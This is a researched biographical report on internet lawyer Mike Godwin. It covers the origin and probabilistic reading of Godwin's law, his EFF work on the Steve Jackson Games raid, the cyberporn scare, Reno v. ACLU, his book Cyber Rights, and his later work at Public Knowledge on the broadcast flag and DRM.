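# Mike Godwin's career in internet law, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation to Wikimedia and R Street

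## Austin, online discussion and the origin of Godwin's law

Mike Godwin is an American lawyer and writer who in 1990 became the first staff counsel of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends civil liberties in computing and online communication. He was later general counsel of the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia. He is best known for Godwin's law, a half-joking rule that online arguments eventually lead to comparisons with Hitler.

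Godwin earned a BA in 1980 and a law degree in 1990, both from the University of Texas at Austin. As a law student he reported for *The Daily Texan*, the student newspaper, and edited it in 1988–89. A biography at Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, confirms the degrees and the editorship but gives no years. The years come from encyclopaedia entries, and no university record was found to confirm them.

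### Bulletin boards and Usenet

Between the two degrees, Godwin took up computers as a hobby. Today I Found Out's *The Nazis, Hitler, the Internet, and Godwin's Law* (2016) quotes him as saying he used bulletin board systems through most of the 1980s. A bulletin board system was a computer, often in someone's home, that users dialled into by telephone to post messages and exchange files. A board with one telephone line could take only one caller at a time, so conversation was slow. Callers read the messages posted since their last visit, typed their replies and hung up. The regulars in Austin included Steve Jackson, a game publisher. The Secret Service raided his offices in 1990, and Godwin's work publicising the raid led to his job at the EFF.

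Usenet, a network of public discussion groups widely used before the web, was much bigger. A post travelled from machine to machine until every site that carried the group had a copy. In most groups nobody could close a thread (a post and its chain of replies), so strangers could argue in public for weeks.

Skirvin (1999) writes in *Godwin's Law FAQ*, a document posted regularly to Usenet, that threads tended to get more heated as they got longer. People started insulting each other over anything they could think of, and eventually someone used the worst insult available, which was nearly always a Nazi comparison. An older file of Usenet lore that Skirvin reprints lists homosexuality and the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein as subjects that reached that point faster than others, and Skirvin adds abortion and gun control.

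### A joke that Godwin built to spread

Godwin objected to trivial comparisons to Hitler or the Holocaust more out of concern for history than for manners. He told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum in a 2011 podcast that they were "papering over" how traumatic the period had been. He gave the example of Attila the Hun. People used to call each other Attila, though hardly any of them knew much about him, and the name became an empty figure of speech. Godwin saw the same thing happening to events within living memory.

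By Godwin's account, telling people to stop had no effect, so he tried something else. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins had coined the word "meme" for an idea that spreads as people copy it from one another, and in the 1980s Godwin read an article about memes in *Whole Earth Review*. The glib Nazi comparison looked like a meme, since people used it because they had seen others use it. Godwin thought a second meme might compete with it if it was catchy enough for people to repeat whenever somebody overreached. In a December 2023 *Washington Post* column, which Outside the Beltway's *Comparing Trump to Hitler* reprints at length, he described the plan as releasing a joke into the wild and hoping that others found it funny.

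Godwin worded the joke as a scientific law: "As an online discussion grows longer, the probability of a comparison involving Nazis or ..." He explained in the *Los Angeles Times* in June 2018 that the pseudoscience was deliberate. He wanted the law to echo the second law of thermodynamics, with arguments decaying over time as physical systems do, and to hint that whoever escalates to Hitler may be thinking lazily. He posted it in various forums and after a while saw other people quoting it.

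Godwin himself is the source for the 1990 date. His earliest post on the subject that Skirvin found in Google's archive is from 18 August 1991 and uses the name "Godwin's Rule of Nazi Analogies". He sent it from an EFF address to a science-fiction group, in a thread that began with an article on homosexuality. Much of what people posted in 1990 has not survived, so the gap of a year is no reason to doubt him.

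Godwin was not the first to notice the pattern. On 16 October 1989 Richard Sexton wrote on Usenet that a discussion "is getting old when one of the participants drags out Hitler and the Nazis". According to the lore file in Skirvin's FAQ, Sexton and others used the rule before Godwin came online, and the name "Godwin's" came from somebody else's list of debating rules. The compiler admits to not having a copy of that list, so this is hearsay. Sexton's own message is solid evidence, but it is an observation about tired threads, and nothing in it suggests he wanted to change how people argued. Godwin added that purpose, along with the probability and the mock-scientific form.

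The experiment succeeded in spreading the idea, which the *Oxford English Dictionary* recognised with an entry in 2012. The evidence for its effect on how people argue is mostly Godwin's own impression. He conceded to the museum that the law had not prevented Nazi comparisons, but he thought it had given people a way to recognise and label the specious ones.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each post in a thread has a 0.5% chance of containing a Nazi comparison, whatever the other posts contain. Each post then has a 0.995 chance of containing none, so the chance of at least one comparison in n posts is 1 − 0.995^n. That is about 39% after 100 posts, 92% after 500 and 99.3% after 1,000, and it first exceeds 50% at post 139.

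With any fixed chance above zero, not only 0.5%, the probability of at least one mention of Hitler still climbs towards one as posts accumulate. At one post in 10,000, it reaches even odds after about 6,900 posts. The same formula guarantees an eventual mention of Attila the Hun, or of any other topic with a fixed chance of coming up. If posts are independent, then, Godwin's law is true but nearly trivial, and it would hold even in a perfectly polite forum where Nazis were rarely mentioned.

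But posts in an argument are replies to each other, so they are not independent, and the details matter a lot. The table compares the simple case with three made-up alternatives.

| Chance of a comparison in each post | After 100 posts | After 500 posts | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5%, independently | 39% | 92% | 100% |
| Rises as tempers do: 0.01% at the first post, 0.02% at the second, and so on | 40% | over 99.99% | 100% |
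| Falls as people calm down: starts at 0.5% and halves every 100 posts | 30% | 50% | 52% |
| 5% in one thread out of ten, zero in the other nine | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Skirvin describes the rising case, and Godwin seems to have had it in mind too. It is a claim about how people behave that could be false, since it requires comparisons to become more frequent as the argument goes on, not just to turn up eventually. The law fails in the bottom two rows. In the last row, the average post is exactly as likely to contain a comparison as in the first row, but the comparisons are concentrated in the quarrelsome threads, and the other nine threads could run forever without one. In general, the probability reaches one only if the per-post chances, each calculated assuming no comparison so far, add up to infinity.

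In a study published in *New Media & Society* in December 2021, Gabriele Fariello, Dariusz Jemielniak and Adam Sulkowski examined selected words in about 199 million posts on Reddit, a large discussion site. They did not find the Nazi-comparison effect at a statistically meaningful frequency. This is evidence against the popular belief that long threads nearly always lead to Hitler comparisons, but it cannot refute the law as worded, because no thread is infinitely long. Word counts are also imprecise, since "Nazi" appears in conversations about the Second World War as well as in insults.

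Godwin meant the law as a warning. When a pseudonymous number-cruncher announced a "proof" of it, Godwin replied in *I created Godwin's Law in 1990, but it wasn't a prediction* that he had designed it to resist scientific proof or disproof by anyone who took it as a prediction, so nobody should cite it as a finding about how people behave online.

### "Whoever mentions Hitler loses"

Many people know Godwin's law as a different rule, in which the first person to mention Hitler loses the argument and ends the discussion. The entry *Godwin's Law* in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, gives Godwin's wording first, then describes the losing rule separately as a tradition in many Usenet groups, and concludes drily that threads in those groups must have a maximum length. Elsewhere the two merged. Tel Aviv University's *As though it really matters* quotes the writer Clifford Stoll half-remembering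 the law as the one under which a discussion's "usefulness is over" once it reaches the Nazis. VICE's *Godwin's Law in the Age of Trump* likewise took it to mean that hope for rational discourse ends at that point.

Skirvin calls the idea that a mention of Hitler automatically ends a discussion "absolutely wrong", but his FAQ is inconsistent. He writes in one answer that a mention of the Nazis in an overlong thread is a fair excuse to stop and declare victory for the other side, but a few answers later he calls declaring victory one of the stupidest possible responses. Usenet users also had a rule, Quirk's Exception, that mentioning Hitler on purpose to end a thread does not work.

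The rule that whoever makes a Nazi comparison loses the argument does not follow from Godwin's law. If every long enough discussion produces such a comparison, its appearance is evidence that the discussion has been long, but not evidence of who is right or whether the comparison is accurate. Rejecting a view merely because Hitler held it is a fallacy, which the political philosopher Leo Strauss named *reductio ad Hitlerum*. Godwin learned of Strauss's remark only years after coining the law. Comparing what a government does today with what the German government did in 1933 is not the same fallacy, and the historical record can support or refute such a comparison.

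Two years before he became the Wikimedia Foundation's lawyer, Godwin had trouble correcting Wikipedia's history of his law. The blog post *Godwin's Law* (2005), whose writer met him at a colloquium that October, says other editors objected when he edited the article. Wikipedia's policies call for sources that readers can check, and it was not obvious that Godwin himself counted as one.

### When Godwin thinks the comparison is fair

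Godwin has never asked for a ban on Nazi comparisons, and he has said so repeatedly since 2015, mostly because journalists keep asking him about Donald Trump. In *Sure, call Trump a Nazi* (2015), an article for the *Washington Post*, he told readers to go ahead and compare Trump or any other politician to the Nazis, provided that they were thoughtful and showed some awareness of history. He gave Ashley Hoffman much the same answer in *Should You Call Someone Hitler?* (2017), an interview for *Time*. He added that every president since he got online had been compared to Hitler, and that a cult of personality would struggle to destroy the United States government, which has a lot of inertia by design.

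In August 2017 white nationalists marched in Charlottesville, Virginia, and Godwin posted a mildly profane tweet inviting people to compare them to Nazis. The Week's *The man who created Godwin's Law against mentioning Nazis in online conversation* described this as an exception to the law, but by Godwin's own account the law does not prohibit such comparisons.

Godwin's 2018 article for the *Los Angeles Times* came out during the separation of migrant children from their parents at the US border. Some people had answered comparisons with the Holocaust by pointing out that the policy was not as bad as genocide. Godwin replied that this may be true but is not much of a defence. He drew on Victor Klemperer, who lived through the Nazi period and later wrote that everything to come was already visible "in embryonic form" in the regime's first months. If Klemperer was right, a comparison with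 early Nazi Germany can be useful well before there are crimes on the scale of the later ones, and the difference in scale does not refute it. Godwin wrote that the law should work "less as a conversation ender and more as a conversation starter".

By December 2023 he was making the comparison himself, where before he had only permitted it. In the *Washington Post* he cited Trump's description of opponents as "vermin", his claim that immigrants were "poisoning the blood" of the country, and his promise to be a dictator on "Day One", and called the parallels to Hitler's rhetoric inescapable. *Politico* ran an interview that month under a headline in which he calls the comparison apt. In the *Post* column he did not repeat his 2017 reassurance about institutional inertia, and he wrote of a possible twilight of American democracy.

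The column also offers a new version of the law: the longer a constitutional republic lasts, the closer to certain it becomes that a Hitler-like figure will try to remove the limits on power. This version uses the same arithmetic as the earlier one and has the same weakness, since any event with a steady 1% chance a year is more likely than not to happen within 69 years.

### The charge that the law silences fair comparisons

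Critics have long argued that, whatever Godwin intended, his law gives people an easy way to dismiss comparisons that deserve an answer. David Weigel called for its repeal in *Reason* magazine as early as 2005. In 2018 Godwin acknowledged that some on the left blamed him for shutting down valid comparisons, and the radio discussion in the R Street Institute's *When to call someone a Nazi. And when to not* opened with the observation that people who find Trump comparisons overheated might invoke the law.

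Godwin addressed the charge in the 2023 column. He discussed it alongside the case of the writer Masha Gessen, who had asked in the *New Yorker* whether Germany's way of remembering the Holocaust might rule out moral questions about Israel's war in Gaza. Two sponsors of the Hannah Arendt prize then withdrew from the ceremony where Gessen was to receive it. Godwin defended Gessen's article as thoughtful and nuanced, and insisted that nobody should read his law as a prohibition or a way to end a conversation.

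That reply settles what Godwin meant by the law, but it is less clear what effect the law has when other people use it. Godwin told the museum that an idea this widely used gets out of its creator's control, and in the same interview he praised the law for letting people be "appropriately dismissive" of bad comparisons. People can also use it to dismiss good comparisons, often without realizing it. Even careful study doesn't always settle whether a comparison is sound. *An American Führer?* (Rosenfeld, 2019) describes commentators, including scholars, as split between those who saw a worrying resemblance between Trump's rise and interwar fascism and those who rejected the comparison.

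The blogger at Outside the Beltway has a more practical objection. He agrees that Trump's language echoes Hitler's and that the comparison fits Trump better than it fits any similarly prominent recent American. But he thinks making the comparison doesn't help, because people have used it so often that it no longer works, it will put off undecided voters, and it invites the answer that Trump has built no concentration camps, when "not as bad as Hitler" should never have been the standard for a president. Godwin made that last point himself in 2018. The two disagree about whether naming the resemblance persuades anyone, and neither offers evidence on that.

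No statement by Godwin on the law from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, but other people still invoke it. In October 2026, The Patriot Post's *NYT Goes the Full Godwin on Trump* (2026) used his name to mock a *New York Times* editorial. In January, NewsBusters' *Of Course* (2026) declared the law "fulfilled" when the radio host Thom Hartmann compared the Trump administration's response in Minneapolis to Hitler's abolition of the German states' autonomy in 1934. Hartmann had named a particular act and year, which is roughly what Godwin asks people to do. The law can't settle whether the comparison is accurate, which depends on what happened in Germany in 1934 and in Minneapolis.

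## First staff counsel at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and Cyber Rights

On 1 March 1990, during Godwin's last year of law school, Secret Service agents searched the Austin offices of Steve Jackson Games, which published role-playing games, books and magazines. They were looking for a document about the 911 emergency system that an intruder had copied from a computer at BellSouth, a telephone company. A copy had turned up on a bulletin board that Loyd Blankenship, a company employee at Steve Jackson Games, ran from home. Blankenship also helped to run the company's own board, Illuminati, and the agents thought he might have stored the document there.

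The Secret Service took three computers, over 300 floppy disks and the drafts of *GURPS Cyberpunk*, a game book days or weeks from publication. One of the computers ran Illuminati, which had 365 users and held 162 unread private emails. The Secret Service kept most of this until late June, and the company laid off eight people.

In *Steve Jackson Games, Inc. v. US Secret Service*, the lawsuit that followed, Judge Sam Sparks (1993) found that there had never been any reason to suspect Jackson or his company of a crime. Illuminati greeted callers with a joke about belonging to "the world's oldest and largest secret conspiracy". Sparks thought the lead agent, Timothy Foley, had probably taken this to mean it was a hackers' board. Foley had also sworn that the 911 document cost $79,449 to produce. In July 1990, prosecutors in Chicago dropped their case against Craig Neidorf, a student who had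 published an edited version of it. By then, according to the EFF's newsletter (1990), it was clear that anybody could buy the same information for less than $20.

### From press kit to first employee

Jackson had trouble interesting reporters in the raid. In *The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Virtual Communities*, Godwin recalls an argument about this on an Austin board called Flight. He thought journalists either hadn't heard about the raid or didn't understand the issues, and he decided to test this. He collected posts from local boards and Usenet, photocopied the statutes that gave the Secret Service its authority over computer crime, and took it all to a friend at the *Austin American-Statesman*, with phone numbers of people to call. He also sent material to another friend, an editor at *Newsweek*. The *Statesman* ran a long story the following weekend, and *Newsweek* covered the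 raid in its 30 April issue.

This publicity does not fully explain how the EFF began. Its founders were John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, and Mitch Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus. Barlow (1990) traced the organisation to an FBI agent's visit about stolen Apple source code, a separate matter from the raid. Godwin claims only that the raid gave Barlow and Kapor a context for their discussions.

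The publicity got Godwin a job. He said in The Austin Chronicle's *Geek Love* (1996) that the EFF first paid outside lawyers, and as the bills mounted, one of them advised hiring a new law graduate at a flat rate. Godwin had just graduated, had no job, and believed he was the only person they approached. The hiring is usually dated to November 1990, although Edge's *Mike Godwin The Defender* gives October. The EFF announced him as its first full-time staff member in its newsletter on 10 December, but didn't give a starting date.

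As staff counsel, Godwin did a good deal of work outside the courtroom. He coordinated the EFF's legal work, co-edited its newsletter, answered legal questions from computer users and lectured to police officers and defence lawyers. He also revised guidelines for searching computers and attended a meeting where the Secret Service discussed requests for its files. In 1991–92, according to Edge's *Mike Godwin*, he chaired a committee of the Massachusetts Computer Crime Commission.

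He also helped decide which cases the EFF could afford. Godwin (1991), in *EFFector*, told supporters that *Washington v. Riley* raised important issues but that the EFF would save money by not getting formally involved. He offered the defendant's lawyer informal help instead.

The same newsletter describes a project Godwin was leading on how the law should treat bulletin boards. Kapor started from the idea that the government should have no more power to censor a board than to censor a magazine, but that the operator should be less liable than a magazine publisher for the contents, since nobody could read every post before it appeared. Five years later, Congress adopted something close to this limit on operators' liability.

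### *Steve Jackson Games v. Secret Service*

According to the EFF's own history, the organisation announced this lawsuit on the day it was founded in 1990, but the court record dates the filing to May 1991. Jackson, his company and three Illuminati users sued the Secret Service, two of its agents, a federal prosecutor and a telephone security expert. The EFF paid for the suit, as Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Invention of Digital Civil Society* notes.

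Godwin spoke for the EFF about the case, and his job was to coordinate its legal work, but he did not try it and is not among the lawyers listed for the trial or the appeal. The published trial opinion lists the plaintiffs' lawyers as Sharon Beckman, Harvey Silverglate and Andrew Good of Boston, Eric Lieberman and Nicholas Poser of New York, and R. James George of Austin. George and his colleague Peter Kennedy handled the appeal, and Shari Steele, another EFF lawyer, filed a supporting brief.

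When the plaintiffs filed the suit, Godwin predicted that it would "establish the Constitutional dimension of electronic expression", as the EFF (1993) later recalled. But the plaintiffs dropped their constitutional claims in December 1992 and went to trial on statutes alone, as Kennedy (1993) explains in *Steve Jackson Games v. US Secret Service*. They had accused individual officials of violating the First Amendment and the Fourth, which restricts searches. The officials claimed immunity, and an appeal on that point alone would have delayed the trial by more than a year.

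| Statute | What it forbids | Ruling in 1993 | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Protection Act of 1980 | Seizing a publisher's drafts and notes in a criminal investigation, unless the publisher is a suspect | Violated | $51,040 to the company |
| Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, Title II | Getting at stored messages without authorisation or the proper legal process | Violated | $1,000 to each of the five plaintiffs |
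| The same act, Title I, which extended the Wiretap Act to email | Intercepting messages without a special court order | Not violated | None |

Congress passed the first of these laws after the Supreme Court allowed police to search a student newspaper's offices for photographs of a demonstration. The law normally requires police to use a subpoena to get such material from a publisher, which leaves the publisher's files in place. Sparks ruled that the agents violated the act by keeping the drafts after they learned, by 2 March, that the company was a publisher. He did not hold the raid itself unlawful under the act, because the agents did not know this on the morning of 1 March, though he added that a few hours of investigation would have told them. He awarded the company $8,781 in expenses and $42,259 in lost profit.

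The Secret Service denied that anyone had read the emails. Sparks found that its people had read all of them and deleted some, and that Foley had never told the magistrate who issued the warrant that the board held private mail. During the trial, the judge reprimanded Foley for about fifteen minutes, after which the government called no more witnesses. The court later added $195,000 in lawyers' fees and about $57,000 in costs.

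The plaintiffs appealed on the one claim they had lost, which was worth at least $10,000 per violation. They argued that the Secret Service had "intercepted" the email by seizing it before it reached its recipients. Judge Rhesa Barksdale (1994), writing for the appeal court in *Steve Jackson Games, Incorporated v. United States Secret Service*, held that the statute's definitions mattered more than the everyday meaning of "intercept". Congress had defined a "wire communication", one carrying a human voice, to include any electronic storage of it, but had defined an "electronic communication", such as an email, as a "transfer", without mentioning storage. Barksdale inferred that nobody can "intercept" an email stored on a disk. An older decision of the same court supported this reading, having held that police who play back a seized tape have not intercepted the conversation on it.

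He also thought the rules for wiretaps made little sense for stored mail. Somebody listening to a live line cannot know what will come next, so a wiretap order has to limit the capture of irrelevant talk, and it expires within thirty days. Police can search stored mail by keyword and leave the rest unread. He cited the Secret Service's claim to have done this, though he acknowledged that Sparks had found the claim untrue.

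The textual argument is strong, and Title II did give the plaintiffs a remedy. But this reading lowered the standard for the police, who could now seize unread mail with an ordinary warrant instead of a wiretap order. Kennedy had warned after the trial that most computer communications are stored in some machine's memory on the way, so police could avoid the wiretap rules by waiting until a message was stored.

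### The cyberporn scare

The cover of *Time* magazine's 3 July 1995 issue showed a horrified child at a keyboard, under the word "Cyberporn". The story relied on a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, and *Time* had exclusive access to it. Its most quoted figure, as repeated in *Census and Property*, was that 83.5% of the digitised images on Usenet newsgroups were pornographic.

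That figure was a percentage of the pictures in groups where people posted picture files. Most of Usenet was text, and pornographic images made up about 3% of all its messages, according to Rimm's own data. Vanderbilt University professors Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak (1995) examined the study at length in *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws* and put explicit material in Usenet groups at less than half of one percent of internet traffic.

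The study was also advertised as including a survey of 917,410 items. Most of these came from a different source, 68 adult bulletin boards whose customers had to prove their age and pay. Many of the items were written descriptions, presumably meant to sell the pictures they described. Senator Charles Grassley then combined the two sets of data when he told the Senate that 83.5% of 900,000 images, "all on the Internet", were pornographic.

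Godwin had doubts as soon as he read the study's abstract. In an online article called "journoporn", he compared its method to visiting the adult bookshops of Times Square and drawing conclusions about print. R Street Institute's *The 'cyberporn' scare of 1995, and the early Web's corrective power* retells the comparison with Barnes & Noble in place of print. He also debated Ralph Reed of the Christian Coalition on ABC's *Nightline* just before the magazine came out.

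He also objected that a study could not both be the first of its kind and show a trend towards more extreme material. *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes* repeats this objection with approval, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a first study can find a trend by taking samples at different dates. The serious problem was the mismatch between the adult boards and the internet, which more data from the same boards would not have fixed.

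Hoffman had raised her concerns before publication, but *Time* printed the story without mentioning them. In July The Spokesman-Review reported that thousands of internet users had joined the attack. *Time* soon ran a shorter article conceding that the study had serious flaws. Twenty years later, in *Finding Marty Rimm*, Philip Elmer-DeWitt (2015) called his cover story by far the worst he had written in 35 years.

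### The Communications Decency Act and *Reno v. ACLU*

Elon University's *Elmer-DeWitt, Phillip* lists the stir over *Time*'s story among the motives for the Communications Decency Act (CDA). The stir may have helped the bill become law, but it can't have prompted it, because the Senate had voted 84 to 16 for Senator James Exon's version on 14 June, before the story appeared. President Clinton signed the act in February 1996 as part of a larger telecommunications law.

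The CDA made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly send "indecent" material to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material online where minors could see it. Obscenity was already illegal online and offline, but the new offences also covered material that adults have a constitutional right to read. A website operator could use age checks, for example through credit cards, as a defence, but a hobbyist posting to a newsgroup had no practical way to check readers' ages.

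The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued at once, joined by the EFF and other plaintiffs, and the American Library Association filed a companion suit. These plaintiffs suited the tactics of Godwin, who told the *Chronicle* that the EFF preferred "the most mainstream plaintiffs" to people like the California couple in another case, who sold pornography from a bulletin board.

Three federal judges in Philadelphia blocked the CDA's indecency provisions in June 1996. Godwin particularly admired Judge Stewart Dalzell's opinion. As Godwin explained it, courts could either treat the internet as part of the press, with full protection, or work out separate rules for each medium. The CDA failed under the first approach. Dalzell took the second and concluded that the internet deserved even more protection than print, because any citizen could speak on it. Godwin thought the decision would be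 very hard to overturn because it covered both approaches. He still worried that the Supreme Court might affirm it on narrower grounds, which would encourage Congress to try again, and he guessed the vote would be 6–3 or 5–4.

He was too cautious. On 26 June 1997 all nine justices agreed that the ban on displaying material where minors could see it was unconstitutional as written. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for seven of them. The government had relied on the Court's tolerance for regulating broadcasts, which Stevens attributed to a long history of regulation, a shortage of frequencies, and the way a broadcast can take a listener by surprise. None of these reasons applied to the internet, where there was room for everyone and users seldom came across such material by accident. Stevens therefore found no basis for giving online speech less than full First Amendment protection.

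The CDA had little chance under that standard. Congress had used two different terms, "indecent" and "patently offensive", without defining either, so a speaker facing prison would have to guess what was banned and would probably keep quiet. The ban might cover discussions of birth control or prison rape. Because people posting online could not keep minors out, banning this speech to minors in effect banned it to adults too. And because the act judged offensiveness by community standards, the most easily shocked community could set the limit for the whole country. Stevens thought that filtering software controlled by parents promised to protect minors with less harm to speech. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, would have upheld the law only where the sender knows that every recipient is a minor.

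Several short biographies, including TWiT's *Mike Godwin*, call Godwin co-counsel in the case, but no opinion or filing that lists him has turned up. Bruce Ennis argued for the challengers in the Supreme Court, and the ACLU's own lawyers led its side. Godwin may have had a lesser role, since his employer was a plaintiff. But in late 1996 he spoke like a spectator, comparing himself to an art critic who had just seen a great work, and the *Chronicle* expected him to be present at the Supreme Court "at least online".

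### What survived, and a remark about retiring

The challengers had not contested Section 230 of the CDA, which bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what another person posts there. If a user libels someone on a message board, the victim can sue the user but generally not the board. The section also protects services that remove material in good faith.

Congress was responding to two court decisions that together made a service safer if it moderated nothing. In 1991 a federal judge compared CompuServe, which did not screen the posts in question, to a bookshop that can't read all its stock, and found it not liable. In 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy was liable as a publisher because it did screen posts. Section 230 removed the added liability for moderating. It also went further than Kapor's 1991 sketch, since it usually protects a service even after somebody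 has complained about a post. Its exceptions include federal crimes and intellectual property. No document found for this report connects Godwin or the EFF's bulletin board project to the drafting of Section 230.

Godwin later wrote that the victory in *Reno* left him wondering "whether I ought to retire from civil liberties work, my job being mostly done." The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, quoted the line in a 2024 Los Angeles Times opinion article, *California and other states are rushing to regulate AI*. FIRE argued that Congress had nearly crippled the internet out of fear, that the Court had prevented it, and that states were now repeating the mistake with artificial intelligence when laws against fraud and defamation already covered most of the harm. Its main example was a California law on deceptive election content, which a judge had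 blocked within weeks.

The quotation supports the history better than the conclusion. Stevens reached his result by asking how the internet worked and how it differed from radio, so a court following his method would have to ask the same about AI. FIRE has other authority for its view, including Justice Antonin Scalia's 2011 statement that the basic principles of free speech do not vary with the medium.

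### *Cyber Rights*

Godwin was writing a book during the CDA case, and in late 1996 he expected it to come out the next spring. *Cyber Rights: Defending Free Speech in the Digital Age* came out in 1998, late enough to cover the Supreme Court's decision and his tearful reaction. MIT Press published a revised edition in 2003. By then he had left his job as staff counsel, which he had held for nine years, according to the author's page he put on the book's website.

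Godwin argues in *Cyber Rights* that the First Amendment should protect speech online as fully as speech in print, and that "the remedy for the abuse of free speech is more speech." He tests this view against libel, sexual harassment, copyright and privacy, the usual reasons for making exceptions. Much of the book is memoir, with chapters on the Jackson raid, the Rimm study and the CDA. He also advises readers to learn to "hack" the news media, as he had done with his packet for the *Statesman*.

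Reviewers mostly liked *Cyber Rights*. *Library Journal* recommended it, and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* put it among the best reading of 1998. *The New York Times Book Review* found the voice "increasingly shrill" over several hundred pages. A reviewer in the *Journal of Information Ethics* considered the book more a personal survey than an analytic study, but thought lawyers could learn from it.

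*Publishers Weekly* had a more substantial complaint, that Godwin saw the issues through "rose-colored screens". Godwin's answer in the book is that people who are free to speak online are far more likely to do good with that freedom than harm, and that free speech is a good in itself because societies that have it are better off. One lawyer's cases can't establish his prediction about how people will behave. A reader could also accept his judgment about whole societies and still think that particular victims of libel or harassment suffer too much as a result of free speech.

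The Rimm affair is probably Godwin's best evidence that more speech works against false speech, since critics discredited a national cover story within weeks, largely online. Congress still passed the CDA seven months later, and it took a lawsuit to overturn it.

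## Public Knowledge and the Wikimedia Foundation

Godwin probably left the EFF in 1999, though no dated announcement of his departure has turned up. Nine years as staff counsel from late 1990 would have ended that year, and according to TWiT, he started at American Lawyer Media, a publisher of legal newspapers, in 1999. He covered online business and intellectual property there until 2001, first as senior editor of *E-Commerce Law Weekly* and then as chief correspondent of *IP Worldwide*. He was also a policy fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington internet policy nonprofit, but the biographies don't give dates for this.

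From 2003 to 2005 Godwin worked at Public Knowledge, another Washington nonprofit, which campaigns on copyright and communications law. From October 2005 to April 2007 he was a research fellow in Yale's law school and computer science department. He supervised student research on law and technology, according to *Wikimedia Foundation hires consultant, general counsel* (2007), an article in The Signpost, a newspaper about Wikipedia written by its volunteers.

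### The broadcast flag

In the early 2000s, American television was moving from analogue to digital signals, and film studios and broadcasters feared that viewers would put high-quality copies of programmes on the internet. Cable and satellite companies scramble their signals, but over-the-air stations sent theirs unscrambled. The broadcast flag, a short digital code that a station could send with a programme, was a way to control copying without scrambling. The code did nothing by itself, because a machine could ignore it.

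In November 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered manufacturers to make all devices that could receive digital broadcasts, including computers, comply with the broadcast flag from July 2005. A receiver that detected the flag could pass the programme to another device only in a protected form. The FCC admitted that mass copying of digital television was not imminent, but it wanted to act before studios moved their best programmes to pay television. Two commissioners dissented in part because stations could also flag public-domain works.

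Nine library and consumer groups, including Public Knowledge and the EFF, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the order, arguing that Congress had never given the FCC the power to issue it. The FCC relied on its "ancillary jurisdiction", an implied power to make rules on matters that Congress did not mention. It can use this power only if the rule concerns communication by wire or radio and reasonably helps it carry out a duty that Congress did assign. The FCC pointed out that the Communications Act of 1934 defines radio communication to include the "apparatus" for receiving it. It argued that televisions are such apparatus and that the flag would help with the move to digital broadcasting, which Congress wanted.

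In *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2005), Judge Edwards rejected this argument for a unanimous court. The definition covers apparatus "incidental to" a transmission, so in his view the FCC could regulate a television only while it was receiving one. The flag had no effect until the broadcast was over, and it changed neither the signal nor who could receive it. The FCC asked for the deference that courts then usually gave to an agency's reading of its own statute, but Edwards held that an agency is owed deference only on matters Congress has delegated to it.

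The FCC's reading had no obvious limit, even if the line between receiving a programme and handling it afterwards may look thin. If its power over "apparatus" covered whatever a device did later, it could have regulated nearly all consumer electronics and computers, as the manufacturer Philips had warned during the rulemaking. Edwards did not decide whether the flag was a good idea or whether it conflicted with copyright law. Congress could still authorise the flag, and Eddie Fritts, president of the National Association of Broadcasters, promised to seek such a law. He warned in TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag* that without the flag viewers might lose the best programmes on local television.

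The claim that Godwin supervised this litigation is often repeated, usually without a source. The court's opinion names Pantelis Michalopoulos as the lawyer who argued the case and lists Gigi Sohn, the president of Public Knowledge, among those on the briefs. It does not list Godwin, but the American Library Association's *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners* lists him, as Public Knowledge's legal director, directly below Sohn.

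When the groups filed that brief, they could have lost the case without a ruling on the flag. After the oral argument in February 2005, the judges doubted that the groups had shown the order would harm any of them, and a court cannot hear a case without such a showing. The groups responded with thirteen affidavits. One came from a librarian at North Carolina State University, whose library helped a professor put clips from a Spanish-language talk show online for a distance-learning course. The flag would probably have prevented this, and the court accepted that one example as enough. Godwin was one of the lawyers in the case. A legal director would normally supervise the outside lawyers too, but no document found describes him doing so.

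### A citizen's guide to DRM

Godwin set out the wider argument in *What Every Citizen Should Know About DRM*, a guide that Public Knowledge and the New America Foundation, a think tank, published after the FCC's order. Digital rights management (DRM) means technical locks that limit how people can copy or use a digital work. Most DRM scrambles the work so that only a device with the right key can play it. If every copy uses the same key, anyone who gets that key can unlock them all, so better systems use many keys. But any player has to unscramble the work to play it, and somebody can record it then.

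The alternative is to mark the work and build devices that obey the mark. The broadcast flag is the simplest kind of mark, and anyone who gets the programme outside the protected system can remove it. A watermark is harder to remove because it is embedded in the picture or sound. It has to be imperceptible to people, detectable by machines and able to survive attempts to erase it. Godwin doubted that anybody could achieve all three at once. Compression software shrinks files by discarding what people cannot see or hear, and this can include the watermark. When a music industry consortium challenged the public to defeat four watermarking methods, researchers from Princeton and Rice universities defeated all four in under three weeks.

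Godwin's main objection to a government mandate was that it would have to keep growing. A rule for television receivers would be pointless unless it also covered the recorders and computers connected to them, and then the software on those computers. People could use any device outside the rule to get around it. Godwin also noticed that media companies tended to describe a proposed mandate as a mere speed bump for honest people, but when somebody objected, they warned that one perfect copy could spread across the whole internet, which a speed bump could not prevent.

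Godwin thought a rule broad enough to work would damage the general-purpose computer, which is useful because its owner can program it to do things its designers never imagined. DRM can also block copying that the law allows, such as quoting a work in a review, and can stop buyers from reselling what they bought.

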